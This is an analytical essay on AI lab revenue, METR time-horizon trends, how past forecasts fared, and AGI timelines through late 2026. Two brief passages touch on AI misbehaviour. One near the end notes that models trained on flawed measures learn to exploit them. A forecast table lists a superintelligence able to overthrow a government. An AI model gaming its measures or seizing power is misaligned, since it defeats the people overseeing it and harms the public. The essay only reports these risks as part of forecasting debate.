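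By the end of September, the combined run rate was about $120 billion, assuming $50 billion for OpenAI and $69 billion to $74 billion for Anthropic, the range 赵 gives in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* ("Anthropic's results are 'good but not good enough'"). It was still on course to triple in a year. To stay on course, it had to reach roughly $145 billion by the end of November, so if OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would have needed $95 billion. At the monthly growth rates 赵 reports for August and September, 3.4% to 6.6%, Anthropic would have reached only $74 billion to $84 billion, which is about what the doubling path requires.

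Both accounts can explain this. If growth comes in stacked curves, the curve for coding agents is flattening and the next one has barely begun. Kharazian found that engineering teams' AI spending had fallen from its summer peak, while customer support had become a noticeable share of the total. Support could be the start of a new curve, but it hasn't grown nearly as fast as engineering did, and customer chatbots can often run on cheap models.

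The evidence that the market is becoming saturated is mixed. Customers have been switching to weaker models, which suggests that better ones are no longer worth the extra cost for much of their work. But frontier models' share of spending by Ramp's customers rose slightly in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. Token use also kept growing quickly, so customers had not run out of uses for AI, although they had become less willing to increase their total spending.

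OpenAI's revenue did not always grow quickly when it released a new model. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (2026) estimated that the company's run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, which included the launch of GPT-6. It rose only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November, although GPT-6.2 came out during that time. TickerTrends sells such estimates, and its November figure of $56 billion is higher than the $50 billion in press reports.

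The episode shows that revenue growth does not reliably track capability growth from one quarter to the next. Revenue growth slowed sharply after July, but the capability scores show no sign of a similar slowdown in AI progress.

The slowdown doesn't settle which account is right, because both predict one at this point. OpenAI's growth also slowed after the ChatGPT boom of 2023, and almost two years passed before coding agents set off the next surge. A lull of a few months is therefore no evidence that the market is saturated. Saturation would become much more likely if growth kept slowing through several more large improvements in capability. A surge in spending outside engineering soon after such an improvement would support the stacked-curves account.

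The divergence could also mean that the benchmarks are wrong. Recent gains may be concentrated in mathematics and other easily checked work that few customers need, in which case revenue could be a better guide to useful progress than the index. The continued rise in token use is some evidence against this, but cheaper tokens would have raised use anyway.

### How revenue pays for capability

Revenue also affects capabilities, because it pays for the compute needed for the next models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It calculates that AI labs' revenue will exceed hundreds of billions before then if it keeps tripling each year. Revenue may therefore be more useful for predicting how much compute labs will be able to buy a few years from now than for measuring what their models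 can do today.

Developers usually buy compute before they have earned the money for it, so expected revenue matters at least as much as actual revenue. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on operations in the third quarter, according to Landymore. 虎嗅网 reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year. OpenAI also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. Forlini cites a source who puts OpenAI's balance sheet at $130 billion. If that is all available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, so a few months of flat revenue wouldn't force the company to stop buying compute.

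Long-term contracts weaken the link further. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. 赵 reports that an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus listed at least $518 billion of commitments over ten years, about 80% of which the company could not cancel. If the $895 billion also covers ten years, it averages $90 billion a year, about a third more than annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

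Anthropic's contracts commit it to more compute, but most of its large customers have made no matching commitment to Anthropic. If revenue slows, its compute will still grow for some time, and capabilities can keep improving with it. But if revenue stays low for years, the company will have to raise more money, renegotiate its contracts or default.

Debt could break the link sooner, because lenders can lose confidence before any AI company runs out of money. Some neoclouds, firms that rent out AI computing power, borrowed to build data centres before they had signed up tenants. Roytburg reports that the bank Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. Blodget pointed out in October that interest rates were rising just as AI revenue growth seemed to be flattening. When news of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave,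 one of the largest neoclouds, fell 12%. If neoclouds can no longer borrow cheaply, they will build fewer data centres, and AI companies will have less computing power to rent a year or two later.

According to 赵, the investor Brad Gerstner thinks the leading labs need a combined run rate of $180 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2026 to sustain the boom in AI investment. On its third-quarter trend, Anthropic would reach about $89 billion, and OpenAI's $50 billion would bring the total to only $139 billion. Gerstner's threshold is one investor's judgment, and Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November despite the slowdown.

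However much revenue AI companies earn, they cannot buy compute faster than manufacturers can make chips. Epoch AI thinks the leading labs may hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total chip production. The industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the build-out from there would require dramatic economic changes.

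## How well have forecasts from these trends done, and what do they imply now?

Most forecasters in 2025 expected AI capabilities and revenue to grow more slowly than they did. In late 2026, OpenAI's forecast of its own revenue seems to have been too high. If time horizons keep growing exponentially, a model that can do a work-year of programming could arrive in 2028 or in 2030, depending on the doubling time. Forecasters give dates between 2027 and 2050 for broader milestones.

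### Scoring dated forecasts

Apart from OpenAI's own target, the forecasts in the table come from four sources. Epoch AI extended the revenue trends of OpenAI and Anthropic to the point where they cross. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with what happened. One of those groups is LEAP, a panel of AI experts and people with strong records of predicting world events.

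| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Anthropic's run rate passes OpenAI's | August 2026, at about $43 billion | About April 2026, at about $30 billion |
| *AI 2027*: run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*: best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Superforecasters: combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
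| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Dborin: open models catch closed ones | 3 December 2026 | About three months behind on that day |
| OpenAI: its own run rate, end of 2026 | At least $70 billion | About $50 billion at the end of November |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the crossover ran from February 2026 to April 2027, so the actual date fell inside it. The error came almost entirely from the forecast of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's run rate was about $40 billion in mid-August, close to the forecast, but Anthropic's had already reached $65 billion in July. Epoch AI had also tried a version in which Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold a year after July 2025. That version fitted the past data better but put the crossover in December 2026, further from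 the actual date.

The companies' internal plans were no more reliable. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected at most fourfold growth. Anthropic's run rate grew sevenfold by July. OpenAI's grew about 2.3-fold by the end of November. If OpenAI's cautious early budget referred to the run rate, it was much more accurate than the target the company gave investors in October.

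Dborin offered the December date partly as a joke. For each month, he took the best open model's score on Artificial Analysis' index and calculated how much earlier a closed model had first reached it. The gap had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December. A straight line through a shrinking gap always reaches zero eventually, whether or not open models can close the last part of it. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed flat at just under five months, because open models had caught up quickly in coding while falling further behind on most other tests. On the predicted day, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used Artificial Analysis' scores and put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind.

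*AI 2027* is harder to score because it contains dozens of predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027.

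The aggregate is 58% to 66% when the predictions are grouped by category, and 84% when it is the median of the individual predictions. The time horizon was moving at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph the forecasters published in 2025 contained an error and did not match their model. The speedup of AI research was behind the scenario in February. By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that the speedup was five months ahead, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

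Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from finding new results, but the gap turned out to be small.

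Famous people's boldest predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among the five high-profile predictions it had settled by September. AI did reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but it did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021 or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These five predictions were chosen for their boldness, so they are a poor sample of AI forecasting, but they fit Todd's conclusion reasonably well. He thinks AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

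It is not yet clear whether time horizon growth will slow as some observers forecast in early 2026. They expected the doubling time to return to seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027, because they thought the boost from scaling up reinforcement learning would soon run out. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of this. But the horizon of the best public models rose from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November, little more than one doubling in nine months. That would look like the predicted slowdown if METR had used the same tasks throughout, but it had to replace the earlier set, which its *Progress Report* (2026) described as nearly saturated by February.

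### Why trend lines miss

Trend lines often rest on very few models or companies, and a close fit is weaker evidence than it seems that a trend will continue. Epoch AI's revenue curves explained 98% to 99% of the variation in the past data, but almost any quantity that has grown tenfold fairly steadily will lie near a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even if its growth is about to change. Epoch AI warned that its uncertainty intervals covered only the noise in the data, not the chance that the trend itself would break.

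A trend's start date can affect a forecast more than noise does. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. At METR's January 2026 doubling times, that would grow in a year to about 17 hours on the trend since 2019, 33 on the trend since 2023 and 81 on the trend since 2024. The best public models of November 2026 reached 27 hours, though on different tasks, so the trend since 2024 was probably the least accurate of the three.

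Yet favouring the long-run trend would have been a mistake a year earlier. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Todd's early forecasts were also too slow, because he often chose a value halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

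Measures also change while a forecast is running. In early 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at the current pace. But METR warned that results depend more on choices of statistical method as the tasks become too easy for the models, so the newest estimates, which influence a forecast most, are also the least stable.

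Forecasters get little warning of a large slowdown because ceilings are hard to see until a trend is close to them. Suppose revenue follows an S-curve and doubles every six months at first. When it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower, so the doubling time has risen to 6.7 months, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. About 19 months later, revenue reaches half its ceiling and the doubling time is a year. Looking for a ceiling too early makes forecasts too low, as happened within months to Ge and colleagues' S-curves for the time horizon.

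### From 27 hours to a work-year

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November 2026. From there, a model needs 2.6 doublings to reach a work-month of 167 hours and 6.2 to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings is log2(target / 27), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach the target.

The table also includes three curves on which the doubling time itself changes. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then n doublings take:

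months = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

| Assumption | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 10% longer | 10 months (September 2027) | 29 months (April 2029) |
| 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 10% less time | 9 months (August 2027) | 17 months (April 2028) |
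| 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 20% less time | 8 months (July 2027) | 13.5 months (January 2028) |

The four curves that start at 3.6 months reach the work-month within a couple of months of each other, but their dates for the work-year differ by more than a year. Data from the next few months would barely distinguish these curves, even though their forecasts for 2029 differ widely.

All these dates refer to success on half of the tasks. METR has found that horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long, so reaching the same length takes 2.3 more doublings. A work-month horizon at 80% success would arrive eight months later at the faster rate, in May 2028, and 16 months later at the slower one. A company that needed 99% reliability would probably have to wait even longer.

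Ho and colleagues made a similar projection in late 2025 from the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They converted the index into time horizons, extended the trend by three years, and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028. Their 95% interval was 2.6 to 30 weeks, a range of 3.5 doublings. They called the forecast naive because it ignored what was driving the trend.

There is good reason to expect doubling times to shrink eventually. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. METR (2026) accepts this argument but points out that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is highly sensitive to how quickly doubling times shrink, and that there is little data on that rate. In the table's last two rows, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months if each doubling takes 10% less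 time than the one before, and after 18 months if it takes 20% less.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested several curves on METR's results and also concluded that the forecast depends a lot on the curve's shape, which the data hardly help to choose. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

### Curves with an end date

An exponential curve keeps rising forever without becoming infinite at any particular time. A hyperbola does become infinite, at a date that is part of its formula:

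h = k / (t0 − t)

Here h is the time horizon, t is the current date, k is a constant and t0 is the end date. As t approaches t0, the denominator shrinks to zero. Each doubling of h takes half of the time left before t0. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, 7.2 months remain, and the horizon becomes infinite in late June 2027.

A small change to the formula moves that date a long way. If the denominator is cubed, the next doubling takes only about a fifth of the remaining time, so with the same 3.6-month doubling today, the end date moves to May 2028.

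Measurement errors have a similar effect. On a hyperbola, the inverse of the horizon, 1/h, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the end date. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 10 hours now and 20 hours nine months later. The inverse has halved in nine months, so it will reach zero after another nine. If the second measurement had been 30 hours, only 4.5 months would remain, and if it had been 15 hours, 18 months would remain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from less than three hours to more than 12, so an error of this size is quite possible.

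Hyperbolic fits have already failed. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, one such fit to METR's data predicted that the time horizon would become infinite on 6 November 2025. Raising the denominator to the second or third power moved the date to May or November 2026. All three dates have passed. The hyperbolic fit had seemed better than an exponential partly because the comparison measured the two curves' errors differently.

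A personal blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fits a hyperbola to each of several series, including the intervals between model releases and the share of code that AI writes. The author chose a hyperbola because a singularity requires a curve that becomes infinite at a finite time, so the choice of curve assumes the conclusion. The share of code that AI writes can never exceed 100%, whatever curve fits its early growth.

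### Revenue and the size of the world economy

Revenue has a clearer upper limit than capability. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue run rate of about $120 billion. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so their revenue would have to grow about a thousandfold to match it.

| Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 years |
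| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 4.7 times (the 2025 rate) | 4.5 years |
| 7.5 times (January to August 2026) | 3.4 years |

If revenue triples every year, it passes 1% of today's world economy after about two years and 10% after about four. If the world economy also grows at an ordinary 5% a year, revenue reaches those shares less than four months later.

Either revenue growth must slow within a few years, or the economy must change so much that its current size is no longer a useful limit. An AI that could replace most human labour might cause such a change by greatly increasing what the world can produce. The calculation doesn't show when growth will slow, because AI revenue could level off at 1% of the economy or at 30%. It does show that revenue can't keep tripling forever at its recent rate. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026, which assumed fast growth,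 is the only one of his forecasts that looks too high.

### What forecasters expect now

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in autumn 2026. Lifland and colleagues give the AI Futures Project's new estimates, and Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives his views in a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

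Kanchwala (2026) reports the forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports the forecast by Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg. Lee (2026) describes the LEAP panel's estimate in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?").

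| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
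| Demis Hassabis | AGI with human-level ability across a broad range of thinking | Two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP panel | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

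The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. A company might automate AI research years before anyone automates 90% of office work at a competitive cost, so the same person could accept both the first date and the last. The LEAP survey also took place in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

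A definition also makes it possible to score a forecast later. Lee notes that in October the *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own predictions, and judged two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Its grade for the AGI prediction will depend on what AGI is taken to mean in a year's time.

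People also confuse the most likely year with the median. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its writers' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The median falls later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks AGI could come soon but might also take decades. A year with a 20% chance can be the most likely one, even though there is an 80% chance that AGI will come at some other time.

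The AI Futures Project's estimates have moved a lot in a year. The group defines an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for this was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August the group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

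In that August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed their method. They no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. To forecast the programmer speedup, they extrapolate the speedup minus one. If that quantity doubles at regular intervals, a speedup of 1.25 becomes 1.5, then 2, then 3.

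METR's assessment in November then differed sharply from the model's forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large by November a probability of less than 4%.

Most of their simpler extrapolations now put automated AI researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model simulates many possible futures. When they kept only those in which the speedup had reached 1.7 by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Adding the condition that the speedup had been 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it grew faster than that in most of the futures that met the first condition.

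Discarding the simulations that missed is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the remaining ones were at the edge of the range produced by a model that had just failed, and the group could not reach a firm conclusion about why. The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for that estimate. If progress instead rose by a factor of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.2.

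### The premises behind the dates

Erdil attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity, a scenario in which AI keeps improving AI research even though the supply of chips and outside data stays roughly fixed. Each better model uses the same resources more efficiently, and this repeats until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research in 2027 and progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

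Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI might soon do all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute, better models must supply much more research labour, that labour must substantially increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must produce enough further improvement. METR's report convinced Davidson that better models increase research labour much more than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the other two conditions, so he now expects automation much sooner but thinks an explosion is only moderately more likely.

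If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a straight-line forecast would fail when it mattered most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model of the period between an automated coder and AI that surpasses scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research with the final AI is ten times as fast as with the first, for the same compute. The period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Progress reaches the halfway point after 15 months. A forecaster who extended the average pace so far would expect the second half to take another 15 months, but it takes three.

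Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as OpenAI made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That took OpenAI more than six years, so progress would have to be more than six times as fast as the average over that period. Anthropic's current pace, about twice its earlier one, is evidence that the loop has started, but Patel's scenario would require a much larger speedup.

Whether the speedup can grow that much depends partly on compute. Davidson argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic view, in which a shortage of chips for experiments would already have cancelled out the extra labour. The shortage could still appear later, and some improvements may work only in very large training runs. Before the November update, Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, and this expectation pushed their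 forecast dates back by about a year.

These limits help explain why one well-informed person can say 2027 and another 2040. If AI automates research while compute is still growing quickly, the feedback could produce a lot of progress within a few years. If the build-out slows first, developers will have to rely on slower gains in chips and methods, and the remaining steps could take a decade or more. So a modest disagreement about how strong the feedback is can move a forecaster's median date by many years. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities for the next few years are not hugely different.

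The remaining premise is that progress on tasks a computer can check will carry over to work that requires judgment. *MIT Technology Review* treats this as the central question, according to Newsroom America. Patel changed his mind largely because AI solved famous problems in mathematics without first learning to ask profound new questions. He thinks AI research needs that ability even less, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mainly want a method that makes models measurably better.

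*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) adds that the resulting improvements tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds. The critic Cindy Wu replied that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model trained on a flawed measure learns to exploit its flaws, and turning a vague goal into a test that resists this takes judgment. Patel answers that AI research already has measures that are hard to cheat, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

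So far, AI has advanced much further on work that is easy to check than on other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to verify are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. Horizons on the easily verified tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on the randomly chosen ones, a gap of between five and six doublings. If horizons on everyday research work at these companies also double every 3.6 months, they would reach today's level for easily verified programming in about 20 months.
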